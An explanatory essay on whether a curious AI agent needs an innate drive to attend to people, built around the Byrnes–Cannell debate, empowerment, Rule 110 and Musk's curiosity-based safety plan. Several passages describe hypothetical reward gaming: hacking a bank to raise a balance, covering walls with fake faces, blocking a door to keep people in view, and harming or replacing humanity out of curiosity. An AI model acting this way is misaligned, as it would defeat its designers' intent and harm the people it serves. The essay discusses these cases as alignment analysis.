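# Does a curious AI need a built-in drive to pay attention to people?

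## The dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings and learns from the results. Programmers can rarely write down a reward for everything useful an agent might learn, so they often add a form of curiosity, which is an incentive to seek out whatever the agent does not yet understand. This incentive doesn't obviously direct the agent to any particular subject, so it could study people and their languages or it could study gravel. Researchers disagree about whether the designers of a human-like AI would have to build in a separate drive to pay attention to people, or whether its curiosity would lead it to pay attention to them anyway.

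Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell argued about this question in January 2022, in the comments under a blog post. In the post, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt had asked what forecasters should compare future machine-learning systems with, given that new abilities keep appearing that nobody designed. He suggested humans as one comparison but warned against relying on it too heavily. Cannell thought the comparison deserved more trust. He wrote that human values mostly grow out of a generic learning system, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's) would develop its values the same way. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and focuses on the brain's algorithms, thought this left out much that evolution builds into people directly. Over several long replies, they found that they agreed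 more than it had seemed and narrowed their disagreement to a few points, including how an AGI would come to take an interest in people at all.

Byrnes proposed that the simplest workable reward for a powerful AGI has two parts, curiosity and a drive to pay attention to humans, including their language. Without that drive, in his view, the curiosity has no direction. The agent might devote itself to the colouring of pebbles, or ignore the world and spend "forever running Rule 110 in its head" (Rule 110 is a very simple program that produces very complicated patterns). He took Cannell to believe that properly implemented intrinsic motivation will direct itself at the world, technology and humans rather than at Rule 110.

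In his reply, Cannell agreed that pure curiosity runs into this kind of problem. He based his confidence on a different motive, empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over what happens next. Byrnes said he was leaving open how curiosity works in detail. So the two were not always discussing the same motive, and much of the dispute depends on which formula one has in mind.

### Reward, drives and curiosity

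An infant lies in a cot with a rattle in reach and a parent talking across the room. A household robot has wheels, a gripper, a camera and a microphone. Both start out knowing very little about the room.

Reward is the quantity that a learning process works to increase. Actions that led to more of it become more frequent. The robot's programmer might award one point for reaching the charger and subtract one for a collision. In Byrnes's account, the infant's brainstem and hypothalamus, two evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain, do a similar job, responding to milk or pain without having to learn to.

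Each such component of the reward is an innate drive. "Innate" here means only that it was present before learning began, whether genes or a programmer supplied it. The goals an agent ends up with are distinct from its innate drives. If the charger is in the hall, the robot may learn to keep the hall door open, even though no part of its reward is for open doors. Byrnes gives the human example of wanting to get out of debt, which no gene encodes and which arises from a long interplay between drives and experience.

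An agent's world model is what it has learned that lets it predict what will happen next. For example, the infant comes to expect a noise when the rattle moves, and the robot a particular camera image after a left turn.

Getting milk and reaching a charger are outside tasks. Intrinsic motivation is reward that comes from learning about the world or controlling it, without any such task. The infant shakes the rattle even though nobody feeds it for doing so. Curiosity is the kind of intrinsic motivation that rewards gaining information. A programmer could give the robot a point whenever the camera shows something that its world model failed to predict, or could instead reward learning progress, which is how much the predictions have recently improved. Both rules are called curiosity, but they can produce quite different behaviour.

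Empowerment, Cannell's preferred motive, rewards an agent for having control. It measures, in bits, how much the agent's possible actions can influence its future state or observations. If the robot can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable results with its gripper, it has three bits of empowerment, because $2^3 = 8$. If the gripper jams and every command leads to the same result, the robot has zero bits.

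Curiosity and empowerment are themselves innate drives in this sense, since someone has to put them into the reward. Both men would build in something general like this, but Byrnes suspects that the designer must also build in a social-attention drive, which singles out people. It could be a term in the robot's reward that adds a point whenever a face comes into view. It could also be a reflex that swings the camera towards a voice, which adds no reward but changes what the robot gets to learn from.

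### Rule 110

Byrnes's example comes from the study of cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together at each step. A cell's next value depends on its own present value and those of its immediate neighbours to the left and right. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule is a table of eight outputs, each 0 or 1, and there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced these automata in 1983, numbered the rules by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. For Rule 110 the outputs are 01101110, which is 110 in decimal.

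| Left, centre, right now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Matthew Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, reduces the table to two instructions. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both of its neighbours are 1s. All other cells stay the same.

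Start with a single live cell (a 1) in an endless row of 0s and apply the table three times:

| Step | Part of the row around the live cell |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 0 |

At the first step the live cell and its neighbours read 010, so it stays alive. The cell to its left has the combination 001 and comes alive, while the cell to its right has 100 and stays dead, so the pattern only ever grows leftwards. At the second step the two live cells have 011 and 110, which both give 1, and another cell joins on the left. At the third step the middle of the three live cells has 111 and dies. MathWorld's *Rule 110* lists the next rows as 11111, a solid block, and 110001, which has a hole three cells wide. After that, the rows get steadily harder to guess. Over a longer run, small structures appear that keep their shape as they travel along the row.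 When two of them collide, they may pass through each other or turn into something else.

Rule 110 is famous for those travelling structures, which Cook calls gliders. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that the rule is universal, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Universality means that Rule 110 can carry out any computation an ordinary computer program can, given the right starting row. That row contains both the program and its data, and the table never changes.

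The proof is a chain of imitations that starts with the Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Cook translates the Turing machine into a simpler device called a tag system, and the tag system into a still simpler one called a cyclic tag system. A cyclic tag system holds a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of other strings, which it goes through in rotation. At each step it removes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was a Y, it adds the current item on the list to the end of the string; if it was an N, it adds nothing. Cook then shows that colliding gliders can imitate a cyclic tag system. A central stretch of the row holds the string, a repeating pattern to the right sends in the items of the list, and a repeating pattern to the left sends in regularly spaced gliders that fix newly arrived symbols in place.

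The construction gives "endlessly complicated" an exact meaning. Cook's 2009 paper gives a method for turning any Turing machine into a starting row from which the fourteen digits 01101001101000 eventually appear if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every machine, whether it halts. So no general method can tell, for every starting row of Rule 110, whether those digits will appear. However much an agent has worked out about Rule 110, there will be starting rows for which it cannot answer even this question.

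The rule is universal only with suitably encoded starting rows and repeating backgrounds, as MathWorld notes, so the proof does not cover the pattern that grows from a single live cell. Even with a universal rule, anyone who has the table can fill in the next row without a mistake, one cell at a time, but jumping ahead is difficult. Neary (2008) showed that predicting the state after $t$ steps is a P-complete problem, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. Computer scientists widely believe that such problems cannot be split into pieces for many processors to work on at once, which would mean that in general one has to go through the steps more or less in order.

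An agent running Rule 110 in its head would thus know the rule perfectly and never run out of consequences to compute. Whether this keeps it curious depends on whether it is rewarded for learning the rule or for finding new consequences, and the formulas differ on this. Clouds and pebbles compete with people for the robot's camera, but the agent could compute Rule 110's patterns without a camera, even in the busiest household.

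### What the two sides claim

People can mean at least three things when they argue over a social-attention drive. It helps to imagine an experiment in which two equally curious robots go into similar homes. The robots are identical except that one also has the drive.

People who think the drive is necessary expect a robot without it never to make much progress in dealing with people or learning their language, however long it runs. People who think the drive only speeds learning expect that robot to make the same progress more slowly, perhaps in a year instead of a month. People who think the drive is not needed expect the robot to succeed eventually, regardless of how long it takes. The last two positions are compatible, but someone can argue for one and mistakenly believe they have refuted the other.

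Cannell wrote that an innate circuit for speech sounds might help an infant learn a little, much as a simple face detector in the brainstem helps to prime the cortex, but that it could not be necessary. In the same exchange, Byrnes called the drive necessary. Elsewhere he describes this as a hunch, says that he does not know for sure, and adds that an AGI might need the drive only early in training. Both accept that newborns have a face detector, so its existence does not settle the dispute. Settling it would require knowing whether learning fails without the detector, or how much longer it takes. Because childhood is short and developers have limited budgets, a long enough delay would amount to failure in practice.

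Saying the drive is necessary could mean that an AI needs it to understand people, or that an AI needs it for general intelligence of any kind. Byrnes has the second, broader claim in mind, since he lists the drive among the things an AGI may need to work at all. A robot that became an expert in chemistry but never learned to follow a conversation would count against the broader claim and in favour of the narrower one.

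A curious agent can be directed towards people without a drive that singles them out. The reward can do this, as when the programmer rewards the robot for looking at faces. The robot's surroundings can do it too. If the robot gets no such reward but is kept in a crowded kitchen, where its microphone picks up mostly talk, its world model will be largely a model of talk, because that is what there was to predict. The same robot in an empty warehouse would turn out differently. Cannell makes this point about infants, for whom speech is a dominant part of what they hear. Training data can have the same effect on a system that has no surroundings in the ordinary sense, since a system that learns from text written by people has little else to learn about.

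The remaining possibility is a motive that leads to an interest in people without being defined in terms of them. An infant can bring a parent from the next room by crying, but has less influence over a rattle. A reward for influence would therefore favour an interest in parents, even though its formula doesn't refer to them. Such a motive is still part of the reward, but unlike a social-attention drive, it doesn't require the designer to specify what a person looks or sounds like.

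These explanations can be true together, and they are hard to distinguish in a real child or machine. Cannell relies on two of them, saying that the infant learns to recognise speech because it is all around, and then learns to produce it because speaking has effects.

### Attending is not caring

The dispute is about attention to people, which means looking at them, listening to them and building up knowledge about them. Whether an AI would be kind, or care about people in the sense of wanting things to go well for them, is a separate question. The robot's bonus for faces doesn't depend on how the family is doing, so the robot could earn it by blocking the kitchen door to keep the family in view, or by parking in front of the television.

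Byrnes counts attention to people among the things that general intelligence may require, but he thinks a capable mind can lack the instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of justice. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who often understand very well what honour is, for instance, but are not moved by it. Cannell, on the other side of the dispute, makes much the same distinction. He thinks that intrinsic motivation is enough to make an AGI powerful, but that such an AGI would be unsafe unless its designers deliberately added something like empathy. Designers would still have to do this whichever of the two men is right about attention.

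Byrnes's later vocabulary makes the separation clearer. When he revised his 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he replaced "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species) with "social attention reflex", partly because the new name resembles "orienting reflex" and "startle reflex". A loud bang makes people turn round however they feel about it. Similarly, a reflex that turns the mind towards other people could accompany malice as easily as affection.

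## The case for a built-in drive to attend to people

Byrnes worries that a curious agent could spend its time on pebbles or Rule 110, because so many things reward close study. He grants that human language is an endlessly complex pattern too, so the agent might well study it. But curiosity alone gives the agent no reason to prefer language. A reward for information is the same for a bit learned about a pebble as for a bit learned about a verb, although the verb is far more likely to help the agent run a household or design a solar cell. Byrnes therefore wants a social-attention drive to point the agent's curiosity in a useful direction while the agent still knows too little to choose one itself.

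"Useful" here means useful to whoever builds the agent. Byrnes objects that curiosity alone "wouldn't do what we want it to do". An agent that became the world's greatest expert on Rule 110 would have learned a great deal, but it couldn't do the work its builders wanted.

The argument shows that a curious agent could overlook people, but not that it would. An agent with no preferred subject has no particular reason to stick to one, so it might study a little of everything, including language. How well that works depends on how many subjects it divides its time among. If language takes a year of undivided attention and the agent spreads its time evenly over a thousand subjects, learning language will take a thousand years, and in practice Byrnes is right. In the crowded kitchen, language would get more than an equal share of its time, since most of what it hears is talk, though even there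 it could be computing Rule 110 instead.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes proposes a drive rather than another remedy because of how he thinks the brain works. He divides it into two parts, one of which, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. In his account, this subsystem starts with no knowledge. Its first outputs are random and might make the infant twitch. They become useful only as experience adjusts the connections between neurons.

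The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, so it doesn't have to learn its job. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires: a large collection of small, specific rules, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. It also sends reward to the Learning Subsystem. He thinks that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, and that they turn out so differently largely because the rewards differ. A human brainstem might reward high social status, for instance, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. (He calls this example oversimplified.)

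This division makes it hard for genes to target anything the brain has learned. An adult's cortex contains concepts of debt and soy sauce, but which neurons encode them depends on that person's experience, so genes can't specify those neurons in advance. The same is true of the cortex's concept of a person. A built-in reaction to people therefore requires the Steering Subsystem to have its own way of detecting them.

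Byrnes bases his idea of such a detector on mice. An expanding dark blob in the upper part of a mouse's view often means that a bird is diving at it. The mouse's brainstem apparently has a circuit that detects such blobs and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. So mammals have two systems for processing vision, the visual cortex in the Learning Subsystem and the superior colliculus in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees and says he would build two sensory systems into an AGI too.

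A face detector could be about as crude as the mouse's bird detector. Three dark blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth might be enough to trigger it. It would respond to some electrical sockets and miss many faces in profile, but these errors would do little harm, since the detector only has to get the learner looking toward people often enough.

The same picture helps explain why curiosity lacks direction. Asked where in the brain a curiosity drive would sit, Byrnes answered that signals about activity in the cortex and nearby regions feed into the brainstem's calculation of reward. Such a signal could indicate how much the cortex has just learned, but not easily what it learned about, because the brainstem has no access to the concepts involved. A detector with its own view of the world would supply that missing information.

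### From faces to kettles

Suppose that the household robot has ordinary curiosity and a detector that turns its camera towards faces. Mouth movements help to predict sounds, so the robot can improve its world model by listening as well as looking. The sounds in turn help to predict events, such as plates appearing after someone says "dinner". People also spend much of the day handling things, so a camera that follows them will see many objects in use, such as kettles and phones. Curiosity drives all of this learning, and the detector only determines where it starts.

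Byrnes lists technology, along with people and language, among the things that an AGI may need a drive to notice. Tools change so quickly that genes could hardly encode what one looks like, so it seems that evolution could only direct attention to them indirectly, by way of people. A learner that already watches people will see the tools they use. An AI's designer has more freedom than evolution did. For language, Byrnes says, the drive needs only a program that can tell speech from other sounds with reasonable accuracy, which he considers trivial today.

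Interest in things can also lead to interest in people, which is a problem for Byrnes's argument. A robot interested in kettles would notice that they rarely move unless a hand moves them, and that the hand belongs to something that talks. In an ordinary home, then, the detector might only save time. The argument that it is necessary is stronger for subjects that don't lead to anything else. Rule 110 is an example, because none of its rows contain a clue that people exist, whereas somebody studying clouds might eventually notice aircraft.

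### Three categories of drive

Byrnes sorts everything that could go into a Steering Subsystem into three categories. The question marks in the table are his.

| Category | Some of his examples | Do humans have it? | Does he expect it in AGIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity (?); attention to humans, language, technology (?); help in setting up the Learning Subsystem (?) | Yes, by definition | Yes |
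| B: everything else in the human Steering Subsystem | Social instincts behind love and guilt; hunger; fear of spiders | Often, but not always | Only if developers work out how to build it and choose to |
| C: everything else, mostly unlike anything in an animal | Raising a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

Byrnes puts a question mark on every example in category A, even curiosity, and writes that he doesn't really know what belongs there. He is more confident that developers will build whatever category A turns out to contain, add goals of their own from category C, and leave category B for later because they can get a working AGI without it. If attention to people belongs in A, the result would be a machine that takes a close interest in people but has no sympathy for them.

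Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as part of his evidence for placing social instincts in B. But he also remarks that the sociopaths he has known were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. They may lack guilt, but they are interested in people, so they don't show whether a mind could become intelligent without that interest.

He also thinks category A may be easy to build. He writes that a competent researcher might manage it after a couple of tries, though it might also prove very hard. If a speech detector is as easy to build as he suggests, even a designer who agreed with Cannell could add one as a precaution.

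Byrnes has grown somewhat more confident over time. In the October 2024 version of his post on the two subsystems, he wrote that the brainstem "definitely" forces attention onto faces and that he strongly suspected the same of speech. His "hunch" was that AGIs would need something similar, "if this drive is necessary at all". When he revised the post in January 2026, he wrote that evidence from newborns and elsewhere "suggests" a mechanism for both faces and speech, and for speech he cited a 2026 paper by Brett Reynolds on language learning and innate biases in attention. He now "expects" that AGIs will need something like it, and he has dropped that qualifier. He kept the question marks and still says he doesn't know for sure. The evidence he added concerns human infants, and his reasons for thinking that a machine would need a similar mechanism haven't changed.

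### A drive for the early stages only

Byrnes adds that an AGI may need these drives only early in training. An AGI that already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information even without a curiosity drive, because it has learned that doing so helps with inventions. An AGI at the start of training knows nothing about the world or itself, so it can't have learned this, and something has to reward it for exploring. Byrnes thinks the same may be true of attention to people. An experienced inventor reads other people's papers because they are useful, but a beginner who doesn't know that papers exist may need a built-in drive to pay attention to people.

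Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, argues for the later half of this story in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure that humans value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and behaviours that help in figuring out the world. An AI probably needs the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and investigating them until it can explain them. It doesn't follow that the AI will have the drive or value the pleasure. Soares compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's wrecked.

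Decision theory has a standard measure that could take the place of the drive. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns the answer to a question before it acts. For possible actions $a$, possible answers $o$ and a score $U$ for how well things turn out,

$$\text{value of information} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a,o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a].$$

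The first term is the agent's expected score if it hears the answer and then chooses the best action. The second is its expected score if it has to choose now. Suppose somebody has moved the robot's charger to one of two equally likely rooms, and looking in the wrong room wastes ten minutes. Guessing wastes five minutes on average and knowing the answer wastes none, so the answer is worth five minutes. The robot should ask a person if asking takes less than five minutes. Knowing the number of pebbles in the garden or the next row of Rule 110 is worth nothing to the robot, because neither would change what it does.

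This calculation ranks subjects by usefulness, which Byrnes says curiosity fails to do. But to work out that asking is worthwhile, the robot must already know that there are people in the house, that they may know where the charger is, and that they answer questions. An infant or an untrained machine knows none of this. Once an agent has a reasonably good world model, the calculation can replace curiosity, and perhaps a social-attention drive as well, but it gives little help in acquiring that model.

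In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, published on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI considers a harder case, in which someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. MIRI argues that a mind wouldn't need an instinct to do this, even though nobody could have calculated the benefit beforehand. It could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and turn them into a policy. For example, it might always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but look into discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. MIRI thinks that even an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with such a policy, because the policy would waste less effort on things like useless puzzle games. It considers this the most likely outcome for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable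 than any human), but not a certain one.

This policy also depends on experience, since the mind needs past cases to study. One commenter under Soares's post wrote that a superintelligence can plan its way to curious behaviour, "but how do you get there?" Byrnes's answer is that a drive helps the mind develop that ability. MIRI's argument is about a mind that already has it, so the two positions are compatible.

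Another commenter on the same post pointed out that machines need to go through the early stage less often than animals do. Every kitten has to play because an adult cat's brain can't be copied into it, but engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot, with only a little adjustment to the robot's body. If Byrnes is right, the first network may need a social-attention drive, but its copies could do without one.

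Byrnes's discussion of category C also gives a reason to switch the drive off. He predicts that a reward for raising a bank balance would work well for a while, then fail once the AI could borrow money or hack the bank's website. A crude reward for seeing faces has the same weakness. An inexperienced robot would earn it by looking at people, but a capable one could learn what triggers the detector and cover a wall with drawings of three dark blobs.

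However, an AI might stay interested in people even after it is no longer rewarded for watching them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* says in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random could develop its own instincts and desires about information, though they probably wouldn't match human curiosity. An early reward for watching people could produce similar instincts and desires about them. If it didn't, the AI would attend to people only while they were useful to its other goals.

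### Elon Musk's hope for a curious AI

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would do much more than Byrnes expects. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said it would build an AGI whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He claimed that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence and Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars".

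This combines two claims. The first is that a very curious AI would find people especially interesting, which Byrnes doubts. The second is that an AI that found people interesting would keep them alive and let them prosper, which is outside the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked both in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He would like to believe that people are objectively more interesting than moon rocks, but the result depends on how the AI measures interest. The most complex and unpredictable thing about people might turn out to be how their fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow fingers in vats. By some mathematical measures of complexity, random noise scores higher than people. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would score something humans find very boring above anything they care about.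 Byrnes gives Rule 110 as an example of the same problem.

Alexander disputes the second claim by observing that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity miserable to serve as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments. And the AI wouldn't need living people for its research if it could scan them and run simulations. Soares similarly says in a footnote that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

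Musk gave a fuller version of his argument in February 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to see how humanity develops. One of the interviewers, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that "we're more interesting than rocks", which is a much weaker claim. Patel objected that people are less interesting than what the AI could turn them into, and asked why it wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk answered this better, saying that getting rid of humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and that the AI would lose the chance to see what humanity became.

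This argument has some force. There is only one human civilisation to study, and it takes up very little of the solar system's matter, so a curious AI would have a reason to preserve something of it. But if detailed scans and simulations held what the AI wanted to know, the argument would give it no further reason to preserve the people themselves. Musk's reply also assumes that the AI would value variety roughly as he does when judging what is interesting. He conceded to Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that he didn't expect humans to control a vastly more intelligent AI.

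He repeated the argument in October 2026, when he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principle for making AI safe was to build in truth-seeking and curiosity. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, the AI would then value human civilisation as a sample of evolution, and people would live rather like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he gave a reason unrelated to curiosity in a December 2026 interview, suggesting that humans are resilient on Earth and could serve as a safeguard if digital systems proved vulnerable.

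Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Suppose trainers reward an AI for every action that looks curious, and it goes on to uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to value what its trainers value, or it may have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Either value would earn the same rewards during training.

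MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives xAI's chatbot Grok as an example. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". This shows how badly an instruction to a chatbot can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about the agents Byrnes has in mind, whose programmers would write curiosity into the reward as a formula. Those programmers would at least know what they were rewarding, though they may still overlook noise or Rule 110.

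Adding Byrnes's drive to Musk's AI would help with that oversight, at least early in training, because the reward would favour people over noise. It would not address the point about fruit flies, which already get more attention from geneticists than almost any other animal.

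## The case that empowerment leads an agent to people and tools

Cannell thinks an infant needs no special drive to attend to people, because talk is a large part of what it hears and other people are its best means of getting anything done. In his account, the infant builds its world model, including a model of speech, by learning to predict what comes next, and it learns what to do with its limbs and voice through empowerment, the reward for influence. He thinks curiosity alone suits prediction but is a poor guide for the roughly half of the brain that deals with movement, decisions and planning.

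He concedes that innate detectors may speed up learning a little and that pure curiosity has trouble with Rule 110, but he writes that empowerment "seems immune" to this problem. If it is, a designer could leave out the social-attention drive and still expect the agent to take an interest in the world.

### From hearing speech to using it

Cannell argues that any competent learner trying to predict what it will hear next will come to model speech if people talk near it all day, even though nothing in the learner singles out voices. He adds that machine-learning systems have already proved this.

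Prediction doesn't explain why the infant starts to speak, since a listener could predict speech very well without ever speaking. Cannell explains this with empowerment. By moving its larynx, the infant changes what it hears next, so learning to make many different speech sounds gives it influence over its future. He considers this "completely sufficient" for learning to speak. But the infant could also learn to growl in many different ways. The reward would favour speech only if the infant's world model distinguished speech sounds more finely than growls, as it probably would after months of listening to people talk.

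Words then let a child affect people, since saying "milk" gets a different result from saying "ball". Once the child has a model of its parents and of other children, according to Cannell, the same reward leads it to look for ways of influencing them. Influencing people is so difficult that it drives much of what most people go on to learn, including how to work out what others believe. He regards social status as a proxy for influence, or even as the same thing, because somebody whose friends listen to her can bring about more than somebody they ignore. The idea goes back to *Empowerment*, the paper in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the concept. They observed that a chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates, much as a person with more money has more options.

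Cannell gave the most general version of this argument in replies that Byrnes inserted into his own post, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). An infant has to infer both the exact position of its arm and what its mother believes, because it can't observe either directly. Both also limit what it can do. It can reach a rattle if it learns to control its arm, and get milk if it learns to influence whether its mother believes it is hungry. Cannell says a general learning signal can't distinguish between these two kinds of hidden quantity, so the infant will try to control both.

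Cannell says less about tools, but the argument applies to them too, because a kettle or a phone increases the number of different things its owner can bring about. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) cites simulated agents that learned to use keys, open doors and push blocks out of the way when programmers rewarded them with approximations of empowerment. It also cites work on agents rewarded for influencing one another. Cannell acknowledges that these simulated worlds are simple, and that programmers often give the agent a finished model of how its world works.

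Byrnes doubts that empowerment needs to be a drive. He argues that a curious agent will learn that influence helps it find things out, and that an agent with almost any other drive will learn something similar. He gives the example of money, which he likes because he has used it to get other things he likes. He also thinks people seek influence partly because they have an innate drive for status, which reverses Cannell's explanation. Cannell replies that a drive for influence can explain status-seeking, but a drive for status can't explain how infants play or how adults approach an unfamiliar video game.

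Byrnes's point about money partly supports Cannell's argument. If almost any drive makes influence useful, then almost any agent living among people has a reason to learn about them. The exception is an agent that can satisfy its drive without help. For example, an agent satisfied by computing Rule 110 in its head would need people only to supply its power.

Cannell also mentions that a designer could easily adjust empowerment to give extra weight to modelling humans, though he doesn't present this as necessary. But that extra weight would be a social-attention drive, even if it relied on the agent's learned concept of a person rather than a crude face detector. The two men agree more about what a designer might sensibly build than about what would happen without such a drive.

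### Measuring influence in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as messages that it sends through the world to itself. If every action leads to a recognisably different result, the agent could work out from the result which action it had taken, and the message has got through. Information theory has a standard measure of how much a channel can carry, and empowerment is that measure applied to the channel from actions to later states:

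$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state, and $p(a)$ is the probability with which the agent picks each action. $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information between the two, meaning how many bits the action and the later state reveal about each other. It equals

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A),$$

where $H$ stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when many different results occur. The second is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and control, because an agent scores well only if it can reach many results and can reliably choose among them.

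Suppose an infant has four different cries and a parent has four possible responses: milk, a blanket, a toy and a cuddle. If the infant uses the cries equally often, the figures are as follows.

| What the parent does | Variety, $H(S')$ | Remaining uncertainty, $H(S'\mid A)$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a different response to each cry | 2 bits | 0 bits | $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits |
| Ignores every cry | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
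| Picks a response at random, whatever the cry | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives the right response 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |

The random parent shows why Cannell prefers empowerment to curiosity. An agent rewarded for meeting surprises could watch that parent forever, because the parent is impossible to predict. But the infant gets no empowerment from the parent, because nothing the infant does changes how the parent behaves. Television static and drifting clouds also provide zero empowerment.

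The formula takes a maximum, so empowerment measures what the infant could do. An infant that always gives the same cry still has 2 bits of empowerment with the attentive parent, because it could have given any of the other cries.

People don't always score higher than objects on this measure. An infant alone with a rattle has 1 bit, because it can either shake the rattle or leave it alone. That is more than the 0.64 bits it gets from crying to the parent who is right 70% of the time. People score higher over longer periods. After ten moves the rattle is still either shaking or not, whereas ten words to a parent might lead to a bath, a walk or a different toy. Cannell's argument therefore works only if the agent measures its influence some way into the future. That is harder to calculate, since ten cries in a row, with four to choose from each time, make more than a million possible sequences.

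### Rule 110 as a private echo

Now suppose the household robot can run Rule 110 in its own memory and choose the starting row. A row of eight cells has $2^8 = 256$ possible settings. None of them changes anything in the kitchen, so this choice gives the robot 0 bits of empowerment over the outside world. But if the robot's memory counts as part of the state, the choice has 256 distinguishable results. The robot then has 8 bits of empowerment over the starting row, four times what the infant gets from a perfectly attentive parent.

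The definition of empowerment allows both answers. Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's influence over its own sensors, but they add that if the agent has memory, the later state could include that memory too. So whether empowerment has the immunity Cannell claims depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

Even with memory included, the complicated patterns that worried Byrnes don't increase the robot's empowerment. Applying the rule can never increase the number of rows that the robot can tell apart, and it can reduce it. For example, if the ends of the row join up in a ring, eight 1s and eight 0s both turn into eight 0s at the next step, so the result doesn't show which row the robot chose. The robot would have more empowerment if it set the row and left it alone. So Cannell is right that empowerment gives an agent no reason to run Rule 110. But it could still give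 the agent a reason to spend its time writing numbers into its own memory, which would be no more useful to its owner than running Rule 110.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot can write to memory and act at the same time. If it can set its eight cells while speaking, it has those 8 bits wherever it goes, so they don't affect where it chooses to be. A person who responds differently to each of four requests then raises its total from 8 bits to 10. But if the robot has to choose at each step between writing a row and making a request, the same person adds only four results to the 256 it already had. Its total rises from 8 bits to $\log_2 260$, or about 8.02, so the person adds about 0.02 bits instead of 2.

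Cannell himself describes the same weakness in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. In a world made of text, he writes, an agent could get nearly the maximum influence over its input from a simple echo command, which repeats whatever the agent types. In a three-dimensional world it could use a mirror, which would show all its movements. Klyubin and colleagues gave a similar example in 2005. If an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash that its own eyes could see, empowerment would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. A robot that writes to its own memory is in effect using an echo command, since it can read back whatever it writes.

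Cannell's remedy is to measure the agent's influence over the state of the world, as its world model represents it, rather than over its sensory input. An echo or a reflection changes only a small part of that state, so it now adds little to the agent's measured influence. He adds in a footnote that humans find mirrors unusually fascinating, especially in virtual reality. This could mean that the human motive has some of the same weakness, though people may have other reasons to look at themselves.

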